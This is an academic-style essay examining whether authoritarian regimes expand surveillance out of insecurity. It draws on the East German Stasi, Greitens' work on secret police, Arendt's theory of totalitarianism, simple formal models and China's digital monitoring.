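# Why authoritarian states expand surveillance when they feel weak: the twentieth-century record and China's digital monitoring

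## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Authoritarian regimes, meaning governments that free and fair elections cannot remove, have long used secret police, informers and files to monitor their own populations. Many now also use cameras, phone tracking and software. Historians and political scientists often argue that rulers expand these systems when they feel insecure. Some writers go further and treat a large surveillance system as evidence that the regime is fragile.

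East Germany is the standard case. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees on 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened. That is the highest figure in the staff records that the historian Jens Gieseke compiled for *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from Germany's federal archive. Isabel Ivanescu and Robert Carlson's *China's Paper Tiger Surveillance State*, in The Diplomat, makes a similar argument about China's cameras. Its subtitle calls the Communist Party's surveillance apparatus "a sign not of strength, but of fragility". Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, reaches nearly the opposite judgement in China Leadership Monitor, where he rates China's surveillance system as far more capable than that of any other dictatorship, past or present.

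### Three claims in one

Part of the disagreement comes from the fact that the popular argument runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Surveillance expands because rulers feel threatened.
2. An expansion of surveillance is therefore a sign that the regime is weak.
3. The expansion does not remove the weakness.

None of these implies another. Suppose a revolution topples a government, and frightened leaders in a neighbouring country buy phone-tracking equipment, although their army is loyal and their few organised opponents are easy to find. The police use the equipment to find those opponents. Fear caused the expansion, but an outsider who inferred that the regime was weak would be wrong, and the equipment worked as its buyers intended.

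Or suppose a foreign patron installs a large secret police in every new government it sets up. If new governments fall more often than old ones, a recently enlarged secret police will be associated with a high risk of collapse, even though no local ruler enlarged it out of alarm. The police may still keep the regime in power for decades.

Surveillance can also leave a weakness in place without being a symptom of it. For example, cities in a comfortable one-party state might buy cameras because cameras have become cheap and car theft is a nuisance. The state's rulers are calm, and states with many cameras are no more likely to fall than states with few. Any danger comes from a possible dispute over who succeeds the leader, which street cameras do nothing to prevent.

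Writers slide between these claims easily. The essay in The Diplomat has fragility in its subtitle, but most of its argument is that heavy monitoring teaches people to hide their opinions and makes officials overconfident. That is a case for surveillance failing to cure weakness, and it would apply just as well to a regime that was strong on the day it put the cameras up. (Ivanescu and Carlson also admit that they cannot predict whether surveillance will shore up the party or backfire.)

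*The Mandarin in the Machine*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes both the police state in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and the convenient digital city services of Hangzhou as "testaments to the regime's insecurity". It argues that the party fears Uyghur separatists in one city and a demanding middle class in the other. That may be true, but if mass policing and the recording of badly parked bicycles both count as proof of insecurity, it is hard to say what a secure regime's cities would look like. To test the claim, we would have to identify periods when rulers felt safe and check whether surveillance grew more slowly then.

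### Regimes, surveillance and repression

A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that also tries to direct society, belief and private life through one party and one ideology. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, traces how scholars came to separate the two. In the 1950s Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski drew up a six-point list for identifying totalitarian rule, and Hannah Arendt treated ideology and terror as its central features. In 1964 Juan Linz objected that Franco's Spain did not fit this description and called it authoritarian instead. Linz meant a type separate from totalitarianism, but many later writers call any undemocratic government authoritarian, including totalitarian ones.

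The distinction matters for surveillance because the two kinds of ruler want to know different things. In economic terms, Wintrobe (1990), in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, contrasts a "tin-pot" dictator, who spends as little as he can on staying in power so that he can enjoy palaces and Swiss bank accounts, with a totalitarian leader, who maximises power over the population. The tin-pot needs to know about plots, while the totalitarian has reason to care what people read at home. Real regimes do not always fit neatly into these two types. Dall'Agnola, in *Authoritarian Surveillance*, classes North Korea as totalitarian, Kazakhstan as authoritarian and China as "posttotalitarian".

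Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people in order to influence or control what they do. Dall'Agnola's definition of authoritarian surveillance adds that it consolidates the regime's power. This is a reasonable description of what rulers want, but it would settle by definition whether surveillance protects them, which is one of the questions in dispute.

Repression means punishing or obstructing political opposition, by violence or by milder means. In *State Repression and Political Order*, Davenport (2007) lists spying as a repressive act, along with bans, arrests and torture. This is reasonable because people who know the police are watching may keep quiet without any arrest. But collecting information is different from punishing someone, and using separate words for them makes it possible to ask whether a government that watches more also arrests more people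 or fewer.

*Preventive* repression targets people or groups before they organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) describes it as identifying, monitoring and tracking potential opponents to neutralise them before they pose a real threat. *Reactive* repression responds to a challenge already under way, for instance by firing on a crowd. Pei, whose book *The Sentinel State* is about Chinese surveillance, told Kuo in *‘The Sentinel State’* (2024) that rulers prefer prevention because once crowds are in the street, they depend on soldiers who may refuse their orders. Prevention requires information gathered in advance, so a shift towards it normally means more surveillance, even if the amount of opposition stays the same.

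The same information is also useful after protests break out. *After a Wave of Protests, China’s Silent Crackdown* reports that China's security apparatus did not prevent the protests of late 2022, but then worked to deter participants and prevent further mobilisation. Whether that counts as a failure or a success of surveillance depends on whether its purpose is to prevent protests or to contain them.

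Rulers also have the alternative of co-optation, which means buying support or acquiescence with jobs, money, services or a share in power. Gerschewski's review describes how parties, legislatures and even managed elections serve this purpose. A frightened leadership with money to spend might raise pensions instead of hiring informers. Fear alone therefore cannot explain surveillance; an explanation must also cover why the ruler chose it over the other remedies, or in addition to them.

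### Felt threat and real weakness

Felt threat is the danger that leaders believe their rule faces. Regime weakness is a high actual chance of losing power. Inferring fragility from surveillance depends on felt threat and regime weakness rising and falling together, and they often don't.

The Stasi added the most staff in the 1970s, even though East Germany was winning diplomatic recognition and its relations with the West were easing. The Bundesarchiv's *Introduction* to the Stasi connects the surge with the ministry's fear of "hostile influences" arriving through the new Western contacts. Gieseke finds no direct link between hiring and dangers to the regime's power at the time. He attributes the growth to a standing distrust of the population.

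Romania in December 1989 shows the reverse: the regime was extremely weak, and its leader apparently had no idea. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, describe how Nicolae Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in another city, visibly expecting applause. The crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead.

To show that leaders expand surveillance because they feel threatened, a historian therefore needs evidence of what they believed at the time, from minutes, internal reports or speeches to their own security officials. Knowing that the regime later fell does not help much. Counts of protests are an imperfect substitute, because leaders may fear protests that never happen and may prevent the ones they fear most. Ritter and Conrad argue in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that once governments repress preventively,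 the dissent outsiders can observe no longer meaningfully predicts repression.

The kind of surveillance a ruler wants also depends on whom the ruler fears. Gerschewski names three sources of breakdown: ordinary citizens who rebel, opposition groups that organise resistance, and splits within the elite. The first two come from the population. Foreign governments, which can invade, spy or finance opponents, are another danger. A leader who fears a coup wants to tap the telephones of generals and ministers, and gains little from cameras in villages. Fear of foreign agents leads to mail interception and border checks. If a regime installs cameras in villages after a split in the elite, something else is probably driving the expansion, or the leaders see a connection between the two that needs explaining.

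Authoritarian rulers sometimes connect threats from abroad, from the public, and from within the leadership. The Stasi attributed deviant opinions among East Germans to "enemy headquarters" in the West, so it could treat a dissident poet as a foreign threat. In China in 1989, a split among the leaders complicated the response to the crowds on Tiananmen Square, and the party's leadership has worried about the combination of internal division and mass protest ever since.

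### What frightened people conceal

Ceauşescu's surprise is an example of what can be called the dictator's information problem. The more people fear a ruler, the less honestly they tell him what they think. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) illustrates this with the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities had been sending him every prize they had, and he moved on to Greece because, he said, the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe concludes that great power gives a dictator more reason to be afraid, since he cannot tell real support from pretended support. Gehlbach and colleagues agree that repression hides discontent, but they don't think it must make the ruler less safe, because the same police who frighten people into silence can also break up a conspiracy.

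Preference falsification occurs when people publicly express views they do not hold because their true views are risky to voice. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why major revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, and their silence helps make the opposition look weak. This misleads other citizens as well as the ruler, so a government can seem unshakeable to its opponents and then lose its support very quickly after a minor event.

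### Measuring surveillance

Any test of these claims needs some measure of how much surveillance a state carries out. There is no good single one.

Staff numbers are the most familiar measure of surveillance, but accurate figures for secret agencies may be unavailable until the regime is gone. Publications in the 1980s put the Stasi at about 25,000 employees, less than a third of the real figure. Even exact records can mislead. The Stasi's recorded staff rose by 24 per cent in 1963, almost entirely because the ministry's personnel office included the guard regiment in its statistics for the first time. Without the regiment, the rise was under 2 per cent. Staff totals also include people who don't carry out surveillance. By 1989 only about 51 per cent of Stasi staff had operational duties, and the rest included typists, guards and students.

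Informers extend a secret police's reach far beyond its own staff, but no count of them is reliable. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that even with the files open, a new study had raised the estimated number of Stasi informers in 1989 from 174,000 to 189,000. A total also doesn't measure how much information each informer provided.

Budgets have the advantage that governments sometimes publish them, but the published figure can leave out much of the cost. In China, Pei told Kuo, enterprises and universities pay for a significant part of surveillance themselves, including the salaries of their own security personnel. And money spent is not protection bought. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, model a ruler who gives a budget $B$ to a security service, which spends $S$ on protection and pockets the rest. If the regime falls, the service loses a share $\gamma$ of what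 it pocketed. With $\alpha$ standing for the service's competence, its best choice, whenever it spends anything on protection at all, is

$$S = \frac{B}{2} - \frac{1-\gamma}{2\alpha\gamma}.$$

A service with much of its money safe abroad has a low $\gamma$ and protects the regime less. The ruler cannot observe this directly, and his best reply is to pay more. In the simplest version of the model, with the ruler's wealth and $\alpha$ both set at 1, a service that would lose everything ($\gamma = 1$) receives 0.50 and spends 0.25 on protection. At $\gamma = 0.8$, it receives about 0.63 and spends about 0.19 on protection. The budget is about a quarter larger, yet the regime is easier to overthrow, even if the ruler is no more frightened than before. The model is very stylised, but it shows one precise way in which a large security budget could indicate weakness. Dragu and Gieczewski's historical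 example is October 1989, when local Stasi offices ignored an order from their minister, Erich Mielke, to begin planned arrests.

Procurement contracts record what governments buy and from whom. They are useful for statistical work because they include dates and places. But they do not show whether the police ever got the system running, and secret agencies have strong reason to keep their orders out of public databases.

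Camera counts are the most vivid measure of surveillance and probably the crudest. According to figures in The Diplomat, Chongqing has about five million cameras, or roughly one for every six of its 30 million residents. That total gives equal weight to a facial-recognition camera with a direct line to police headquarters and one that watches a shop's delivery bay.

Comparisons of surveillance in China and East Germany depend heavily on the measure used. Pei estimates from local data that China's main domestic security bureau has about 100,000 agents. It would have 8.4 million at the Stasi's ratio of staff to population. China therefore looks lightly watched when measured by headcount, although it is among the most heavily watched countries when measured by cameras. Pei's explanation is that Chinese authorities spread the work over ordinary police, neighbourhood committees, state firms, universities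 and a large number of informants, few of whom appear in a count of secret policemen.

### Five explanations for expansion

Scholars and governments offer five main reasons why surveillance grows, and more than one can apply to the same build-up.

- The threat explanation is that rulers expand surveillance because they feel less secure.
- On the ideological explanation, they expand it because they want to know and remake society, whether or not anyone is challenging them.
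- The opportunity explanation points to money and technology: states watch more when watching becomes affordable.
- According to the institutional explanation, growth comes from the agencies, officials and suppliers who gain from it.
- The public-order explanation, the one that governments themselves usually give, is that surveillance expands to fight crime and run services.

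## The case that insecurity drives surveillance

Leaders learn from free elections roughly how many voters oppose them and in which districts. Rulers who do not hold free elections never get this information. The threat explanation has four steps: these rulers cannot measure their support, their opponents conceal their views out of fear, a new danger makes early warning more valuable, and watching people does a regime less damage than shooting them.

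### From ignorance to informers

The dictator's information problem leaves a ruler unsure how much support he really has. Wintrobe (2001) calls this insecurity the dictator's dilemma.

Gehlbach and colleagues turn the dilemma into a model. Let $p$ be the probability that the ruler is popular, before anyone has cheered or jeered. A popular ruler always gets applause. An unpopular one gets it with probability $q$, which is higher in harsher regimes because more people are afraid to withhold it. Once the crowd has applauded, the probability that the ruler is popular becomes

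$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

To put illustrative numbers on this, let $p$ be 0.4. In a mild regime with $q$ at 0.1, applause lifts the probability to 0.87. In a harsh one with $q$ at 0.9, it lifts the probability only to 0.43, so the ruler has learned almost nothing. He can call out the security forces, which costs money and may be pointless, or he can trust the applause and perhaps lose everything. Informers and intercepted letters offer a way out, provided that people are more candid in private than in the public square. (Gehlbach and colleagues assume that under a harsh regime they often aren't.)

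A ruler also needs to know who his opponents are. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu distinguishes two kinds of ignorance under dictatorship. Citizens do not know how many others share their discontent, which makes it hard to organise, and the ruler does not know which citizens are his committed opponents. Xu calls these opponents radicals and argues that a successful protest needs both them and a larger number of moderates. A ruler who cannot tell the two groups apart has to buy off the general population with welfare or public services, in the hope that the moderates will stay at home. If he can identify the radicals, he can detain or harass that small group instead, which costs much less.

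When something alarms the leadership, such as a revolution next door or a spreading strike, the ruler's ignorance becomes more dangerous and early information more valuable. Two policemen can frighten an organiser before a rally, but it may take an army to disperse a crowd of fifty thousand. Alarm makes reports on the public mood more valuable only while the ruler is unsure of that mood. If he is certain that the whole country hates him, he will keep his troops ready regardless of the reports, and will need his informers only for the names of organisers.

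The alternative to surveillance is large-scale, indiscriminate violence, which Xu says can lead to foreign sanctions, lost output, splits in the elite and a backlash that brings out more protesters. Surveillance draws less attention because it rarely produces photographs of dead people, many of its targets never find out about it, and a government can present the visible part, such as street cameras, as ordinary policing.

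Most of this reasoning applies to calm rulers as well as frightened ones, since all dictators lack honest information and nearly all would prefer to avoid a massacre. The distinctive claim of the threat explanation is that surveillance grows when leaders become more alarmed, and that claim needs its own evidence. Alarmed leaders can also respond in ways other than surveillance. In a survey of research on non-democracies, Sonin (2026) lists propaganda, election fraud, purges and the appointment of loyalists to jobs that require competence among dictators' responses to challenges.

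### States answer challenges with repression

The best statistical support for the threat explanation comes from research on repression in general. Davenport reviewed some forty years of this work in 2007 and reported that every statistical study of the question had found that challenges to the status quo increase repression. He named this regularity, which held across countries, periods and methods of measurement, the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness". Studies disagree about the reverse relationship, with some finding that repression reduces dissent, others that it increases dissent, and others that it has no effect. Davenport uses the term "Punishment Puzzle" for the fact that governments consistently respond to dissent with repression even though repression does not consistently reduce it.

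The law supports the threat explanation less directly than it seems to. The studies behind it mostly measure acts such as arrests, killings and torture, and they rely on newspapers and human rights reports, which seldom mention tapped telephones. Davenport also concedes that researchers do not know what authorities perceive when they react to a challenge. By most accounts, the American Communist Party was quite tame between the 1930s and the 1960s, yet the government's campaign against it was severe. Davenport expects governments to respond to what challengers want as well as to what they do, and to repress most harshly those who want to replace the leaders or the whole system.

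Davenport's law also weakens where governments repress preventively. Ritter and Conrad showed this by combining rainfall data for African provinces and American states with records of dissent and repression. They used rainfall because it affects protest but no government controls it. The law is therefore least reliable for states that depend on watching people.

In *Licensing Repression*, Davenport (2015) describes governments that identify a threat before any dissent takes place, as Washington did with communists during the Red Scare. They "license" themselves to use coercion without the political damage it would normally bring. A government's public warnings are therefore poor evidence that its leaders are afraid, because leaders may also issue them to gain coercive powers.

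Repression is also slow to change. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, which uses a database of spells of repression from 1976 to 2006, describes it as sticky and largely non-adaptive. Davenport and Loyle, in *The States Must Be Crazy*, ask why authorities keep using coercion when its results are so uncertain. If surveillance is just as slow to change, fear might explain why one ruler builds a secret police but not why his successors keep it.

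### Fear of a coup and fear of the crowd

The argument so far has been about how much threat rulers face. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens (2016) argues that the source of the threat matters more than the amount. Her main cases are Taiwan, the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, and South Korea under the military rulers Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan.

A ruler cannot get the best protection against both coups and popular uprisings, a problem Greitens calls the coercive dilemma. Rulers therefore build their security agencies for whichever danger worries them more when they take power. A ruler who fears a coup does not want one efficient secret police, since its chief would be well placed to overthrow him. He divides the work among rival agencies and recruits from a narrow ethnic, regional or social group that he trusts. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, for example, had several overlapping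 agencies with no coordinating authority. A ruler who fears a popular uprising wants a single agency with informants throughout society, such as East Germany's Stasi.

The choice affects how much the state knows. Rival agencies report on one another, keep information to themselves and compete for the ruler's favour by being brutal. An agency that draws its staff from one group also has trouble learning about everyone else. With poor intelligence, the police cannot pick out individual opponents, so they use more violence and aim it less carefully. In the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*, Greitens calls the result a paradox, because rulers who start out fearing a popular uprising tend, over time, to be less violent towards the population than rulers who don't. Violence fell in Taiwan during the 1950s and rose steadily in the Philippines under Marcos.

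If Greitens is right, the claim that insecurity drives surveillance is too broad, because the effect depends on what the ruler fears. Fear of a popular uprising produces a state that watches the whole population, while fear of a coup can produce one that watches the population badly, however frightened the ruler is. Greitens calculates that Saddam's Iraq had one member of the internal security agencies for every 5,090 people, compared with one for every 132 in Taiwan and one for every 166 in East Germany (excluding informants). Iraq's lower staffing probably doesn't mean that Saddam felt safer than the rulers of the other two. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because the book does not explain where the staff figures come from.

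The political scientist Joseph Wright made that complaint about sources in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), where he and other reviewers debated the book with Greitens. He also raised a more basic objection, that a ruler who expects a coup soon would be foolish to break up the security agencies, because their chiefs can retaliate. He cites research by Jun Koga Sudduth showing that leaders tend to make such changes when the risk of a coup is low. Greitens replied that the timing in her theory is similar. In her account, rulers redesign their security forces in roughly their first three years, while they are still strong enough to do it, and the agencies defend the arrangement after that.

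This exchange affects whether we can infer weakness from surveillance. Greitens and Sudduth both argue that rulers reorganise their security forces when they are in a strong position. These rulers may well worry about the future, but a ruler in serious trouble often can't risk the reform. Because the design then lasts for years, the secret police that outsiders see today may reflect what a leader feared decades ago.

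### Rulers who fear their own police

Any ruler who wants to watch a whole country has to delegate the job, and he cannot easily check how well his agents do it. Economists call this moral hazard. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models two forms of it. Security agents can use their political influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gets from holding power, or they can enrich themselves through corruption that does not reduce the ruler's share.

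Dragu and Przeworski find that a ruler is more likely to survive when political influence is the only way agents can benefit themselves, even though someone else pays for corruption. The agents are better off too. Opportunities for corruption distort their incentives to prevent threats, which is the job the ruler needs them to do. Similarly, in Dragu and Gieczewski's model of security budgets, officers with money safe abroad work less hard to save the regime.

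A ruler's fear of his own secret police complicates the threat explanation. He may be alarmed by the population and still not enlarge the secret police, because a larger agency would be more dangerous to him. Or he may set up a second agency to watch the first, which would increase total staff even if public unrest had not grown.

### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much an outsider can infer from the size of a surveillance system.

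A ruler chooses an amount of surveillance $s$. Each unit costs $c$. The threat, meaning the probability of overthrow if he watches nobody, is $\theta$, and surveillance reduces this probability to $\theta/(1+s)$. Being overthrown would cost him $L$. He therefore minimises

$$c\,s+\frac{L\,\theta}{1+s}.$$

He keeps adding surveillance until one more unit costs as much as the expected loss it prevents, which happens when $c = L\theta/(1+s)^2$. Rearranging gives his best choice,

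$$s^*=\sqrt{\frac{L\theta}{c}}-1,$$

or zero if $L\theta$ is smaller than $c$. The table starts from a baseline and changes one quantity at a time.

| Situation | $c$ | $L$ | $\theta$ | Surveillance $s^*$ | Spending $c\,s^*$ | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 100 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Threat quadruples | 1 | 100 | 0.16 | 3 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Stakes quadruple | 1 | 400 | 0.04 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 |
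| Price falls to a quarter | 0.25 | 100 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Surveillance triples in each of the last three rows. When the threat has grown, the ruler responds sensibly but still ends up twice as likely to fall as before, whereas he ends up half as likely to fall when the stakes have grown or the price has dropped. A count of cameras cannot distinguish these situations. Knowing the budget helps identify the fall in price, because spending goes down while surveillance goes up, but it does not help distinguish a greater threat from higher stakes, since spending is 3 in both. Neither more surveillance nor more spending is enough on its own to show that a ruler is weak.

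*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, which presents a theory of how autocracies degenerate, argues that repression reduces the immediate threat to a regime but raises the dictator's future stakes. A ruler who has jailed thousands of people has more to fear from losing office than one who has jailed none, so he would buy more surveillance even if his chance of losing office had not changed.

The model also separates felt threat from real weakness. The ruler acts on his estimate of $\theta$, which may be wrong. If he believes it is 0.16 when it is really 0.04, he chooses $s=3$ and his true risk is 0.01. If he believes it is 0.04 when it is really 0.16, he chooses $s=1$ and his true risk is 0.08. The ruler who overestimates the threat therefore has three times the surveillance of the one who underestimates it, and an eighth of the risk.

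All of this assumes that surveillance always reduces the danger. If it makes people hide their opinions and so misleads the ruler, the remaining risk could be higher than the table indicates.

### When growth slows

Writers who apply the threat explanation to China focus on the economy. For decades, rising incomes gave people a reason to put up with one-party rule. If growth slows, the party has less to hand out and must rely more on control. Minxin Pei told China Leadership Monitor that an expectation of this kind led him to write his book on Chinese surveillance. But he also warned that a slump would leave local governments, which pay for about 85 per cent of domestic security, short of money for equipment.

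Those two effects can cancel out. Suppose that in the model a slump doubles both the threat and the effective price of surveillance, because money is scarcer. Then $s^*$ stays at 1 while the remaining risk rises from 0.02 to 0.04, so the regime is weaker but does not expand surveillance. A slump leads to more surveillance only if it frightens the leadership more than it strains the budget, or if the leadership protects the security budget and cuts something else.

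Xu's theory also predicts that surveillance will rise and welfare will fall, but because of digital technology rather than slower growth. The technology makes it easier to identify radicals, so the ruler can spend less on keeping everybody else content. This can happen without anybody being more frightened than before. The order of events should help to distinguish the two explanations. If scarcity is the cause, the money for co-optation runs short before surveillance expands, whereas if technology is the cause, the new system arrives before the cuts, possibly while the economy is doing well.

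### Could anything refute it?

The threat explanation can be made to fit any evidence. If a regime expands surveillance after protests, a defender of the explanation can say the protests frightened it. If there were no protests, the defender can say that the regime feared future ones or that earlier surveillance had prevented them. A leader who sounds worried can be cited as evidence of fear, and so can one who sounds confident, on the grounds that he is hiding it. If every expansion counts as proof of fear, the explanation adds nothing to the observation that rulers expand surveillance.

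Careful research can have the same problem. In the roundtable that Feaver and colleagues held, Risa Brooks pointed to Hosni Mubarak, who prevented a coup in Egypt for three decades by making a bargain with the army. That bargain may have been why he did not fear a coup, but a researcher might take his lack of fear as evidence that he had no need to divide his security forces. Measured this way, a leader's sense of threat partly depends on the institutions it is meant to explain.

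Wright found a related problem in the Philippine case. A main piece of evidence that Marcos feared a coup is a diary entry from April 1972, after he had begun to reorganise the security forces. Greitens answered that the earlier period is not a fair comparison, because Marcos was an elected president with different tools until he declared martial law in 1972. She also expects this kind of fear to reinforce itself, because agencies built to detect coups mostly send back warnings about coups. That is plausible, but it means a record of a leader's fears is much stronger evidence if it dates from before the expansion.

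Greitens at least went looking for such records. She used rulers' diaries, papers from the security agencies, American archives and more than 140 interviews. With evidence of that kind, the explanation can fail. The following observations would count against it:

- Private records from the months before an expansion show leaders who felt secure.
- Planning, hiring or purchasing began before the event that supposedly caused the alarm.
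- Surveillance grows as quickly in calm periods as in tense ones, or it follows the price of equipment and ignores unrest.
- The leaders fear one group and the new surveillance covers another. If they expect a plot among the generals, for example, a large increase in village informers needs some other explanation.
- Within one country, new systems go first to rich, quiet districts, while the places that worry the leadership wait.
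- Regimes with similar fears and similar means respond differently, with some turning to surveillance and others to pensions or soldiers.

No single item would be decisive. A build-up can have several causes, and a regime might install cameras in a rich city first because the city can pay for them. A secret police that fails to shrink once the danger has passed is even weaker evidence against the threat explanation, since Greitens and *The Death and Life of State Repression* both give reason to expect agencies to outlast the fears that created them. But anyone who defends the threat explanation on those grounds has to accept a narrower version of it, which explains when surveillance grows but explains little about how much of it a regime has at any given moment. Tests should therefore compare growth in surveillance with changes in what leaders feared.

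## The case that ideology and the wish to remake society drive surveillance

The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that the secret police under Hitler and Stalin grew "when actually no opponents were left to be spied upon". If fear drives surveillance, a ruler who has crushed his opponents should need fewer police. Arendt concluded that these regimes wanted to dominate everyone completely, whether or not anyone was resisting.

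### Police without opponents

Arendt accepted that fear explains a totalitarian regime's first years, when, she thought, it behaves like other dictatorships and its police hunt down former opponents and break up secret organisations. She dated the end of this stage to about 1930 in the Soviet Union and 1935 in Germany. The worst terror came afterwards. *Totalitarianism* (1969), a review article on the classic theories, quotes her as writing that terror increased "in inverse ratio to the existence of internal political opposition", so on her view opposition had been holding terror back.

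After the first stage, the police pursue what Arendt called objective enemies. An ordinary secret police arrests *suspects*, people it thinks might act against the government because of their past or character. An *objective enemy* is someone whom government policy places in a hostile category, whatever he has done or wants to do. Arendt compared him to the carrier of a disease. Her first examples are Jews in Nazi Germany and descendants of the old ruling classes in Soviet Russia. Unlike a suspect, an objective enemy has no chance of clearing his name, because nobody has accused him of anything in particular.

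The categories of enemy also change. Arendt lists the Soviet ones in order: the old ruling classes, the kulaks (peasants whom the state classed as rich), people of Polish origin, Tatars and Volga Germans, returning prisoners of war, and finally Jews. When the government had finished with one group, it turned on another. Arendt took this sequence as evidence that the regime needed enemies as such and was not responding to any particular one.

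This account contradicts the threat explanation about the purpose of the police. If rulers watch people because they feel insecure, the police must find out who is dangerous. The job of Arendt's totalitarian police is instead "to be on hand when the government decides to arrest a certain category", and they "serve the goal of total domination rather than the security of the regime".

Arendt knew that the rulers talked about danger. In 1937 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told army staff that the police had to keep growing because a future war would have a front inside Germany. She thought he was posing as an ordinary tyrant. She pointed out that during the war he used SS troops inside Germany only to run concentration camps and guard foreign slave labourers. But this is weak evidence about his motives in 1937, since people often prepare for dangers that never arrive.

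### Is the objective enemy only a feared enemy?

In several of Arendt's own examples, the regime seems to have acted from fear. The Volga Germans, for instance, became objective enemies while the Soviet Union was at war with Germany. She concedes that the choice of target group is "never entirely arbitrary", although her reason is that the victims must look like plausible enemies in propaganda.

Arendt's idea of the *possible crime* raises the same difficulty. In her account of the Moscow Trials, in which Stalin had old Bolshevik leaders condemned, the reasoning was roughly that a crisis might come and topple Stalin, and that a new government might then have to make terms with Hitler. Stalin therefore declared that a plot to bring all this about already existed. Arendt presents this as ideological logic that has lost touch with fact, but it could equally be the reasoning of a man very frightened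 of losing power.

A ruler can also have strategic reasons to choose victims by category. *A Theory of Demographically Targeted Repression* models a regime that does this without hating the group it targets. The threat of repression can drive people to oppose the regime in self-defence, and targeting one group makes it harder for different groups to act together. For example, everyone has some reason to resist police who might come for anyone, but the majority is safer staying at home if the police come only for one minority. Targeting by category therefore does not by itself show an ideological motive.

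Police with poor intelligence can produce the same result because they cannot pick out individual opponents. Better information should make a frightened ruler more selective, but a ruler who regards belonging to a group as an offence in itself would use that information to find more members.

Arendt's case is stronger where persecution made the regime less secure. She notes that the Nazis began depopulating the occupied East in 1940 despite the loss of manpower and serious military consequences. A government concerned only with survival would not have weakened its war effort that way.

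Fear could play a part even here, because a felt threat can be imaginary. If Nazi leaders believed that Jews were plotting to destroy Germany, they felt threatened, and ideology was the source of the feeling. Arendt denied that they believed it. In her account, ordinary party members believed in the conspiracies, while the inner circle around the leader used them only to organise the masses. Her disagreement with the threat explanation depends heavily on this claim about what a few dozen men privately thought. Without it, the objective enemy could be one the leaders feared for absurd reasons.

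Terror could also increase as opposition declines because terror destroys opposition. Arendt's argument requires that the opposition disappeared before the police grew. She made this factual claim about two countries before historians could use the Soviet archives, and she relied partly on a defector's memoir that, as *Totalitarianism* points out, she herself called "a highly questionable source".

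### Police and purges as normal parts of the system

Friedrich and Brzezinski included the secret police in their six-point definition of totalitarian rule. According to Brooker's *Non Democratic Regimes*, the six features are an ideology, a single party typically led by one person, a terroristic police, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons, and a centrally directed economy.

Friedrich and Brzezinski thought the police existed because of the ideology. A party that believes its doctrine is infallible cannot account for honest disagreement, and it develops what they called a "violent passion for unanimity". Once the police have destroyed the obvious enemies, they search the rest of society, and then the party itself, for people who deviate or might deviate. Even indifferent people become a problem for such a party, though they would not be one for a dictator who only wants to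 avoid being overthrown.

They were less pessimistic than Arendt. They thought churches and universities could remain "islands of separateness", and that terror might decline as conformity became a habit and a new generation grew up indoctrinated. Friedrich later withdrew their original claim that totalitarian regimes tend to become more totalitarian over time. *The Totalitarian Syndrome* reproduces the 1965 wording, which describes the police feature as a system of terror "physical or psychic". That is broad enough to include a government that rarely arrests anybody, which makes the theory harder to refute.

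A definition can't serve as evidence, however. If a regime counts as totalitarian only when it has a terroristic police, the fact that all totalitarian regimes have one doesn't show why they built it. The causal claim needs a separate test, such as whether regimes with ambitious doctrines watch people more closely than equally threatened regimes with modest doctrines.

Brzezinski made a more specific argument about purges in *The Permanent Purge*. He held that the need for them "will not diminish with the growing stability of the totalitarian regime", according to The Harvard Crimson's January 1956 report *Purge Permanent Aspect of Russia, Brzezinski States*. Outsiders, by contrast, tended to see each Soviet purge as a sign of crisis. Unlike a constitutional government, the Soviet system had no accepted way of replacing officials and did not keep its leaders in contact with the public, so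 the leadership used purges to remove some people, promote others and frighten the rest. One of Brzezinski's chapter titles calls the purge a "technique" of government.

Brzezinski (1956), in *Totalitarianism and Rationality*, also doubted that these regimes were fragile. He thought internal revolt was unlikely to overthrow them unless a foreign enemy had already put them in mortal danger, as happened in Italy, or the movement was still trying to make the country totalitarian. If he was right, a large secret police was a normal feature of regimes that were hard to overthrow. The collapse of communist governments across Eastern Europe in 1989, without a foreign invasion, counts against his forecast, though he could have answered that they were no longer the regimes he had described.

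His argument also includes fear. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that totalitarian leaders are so isolated that they live in "constant suspicion", and that the universal support they demand misleads them about their strength. This is the dictator's information problem. It is permanent, so it cannot explain why police forces grow in some years and not in others.

### Reading the nation's letters

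Arendt explains why police might arrest harmless people, but she is less helpful on why a state would want to know their opinions. Her totalitarian police mostly ignore what future victims think and need only a list of who belongs to the targeted category. The historian Peter Holquist addresses the state's interest in opinions in *Information Is the Alpha and Omega of Our Work* (1997).

In 1913 the tsar's secret mail-opening offices employed 49 people in the whole Russian Empire to read the letters of diplomats and suspected revolutionaries. In 1920 the Soviet government employed about 10,000 people to read nearly all mail and summarize the public mood. The natural explanation for this increase is Bolshevism. Kvapilova, in *Bolshevik Surveillance in Historiography*, attributes this view to an older group of historians, though some of them blamed Russian political culture instead.

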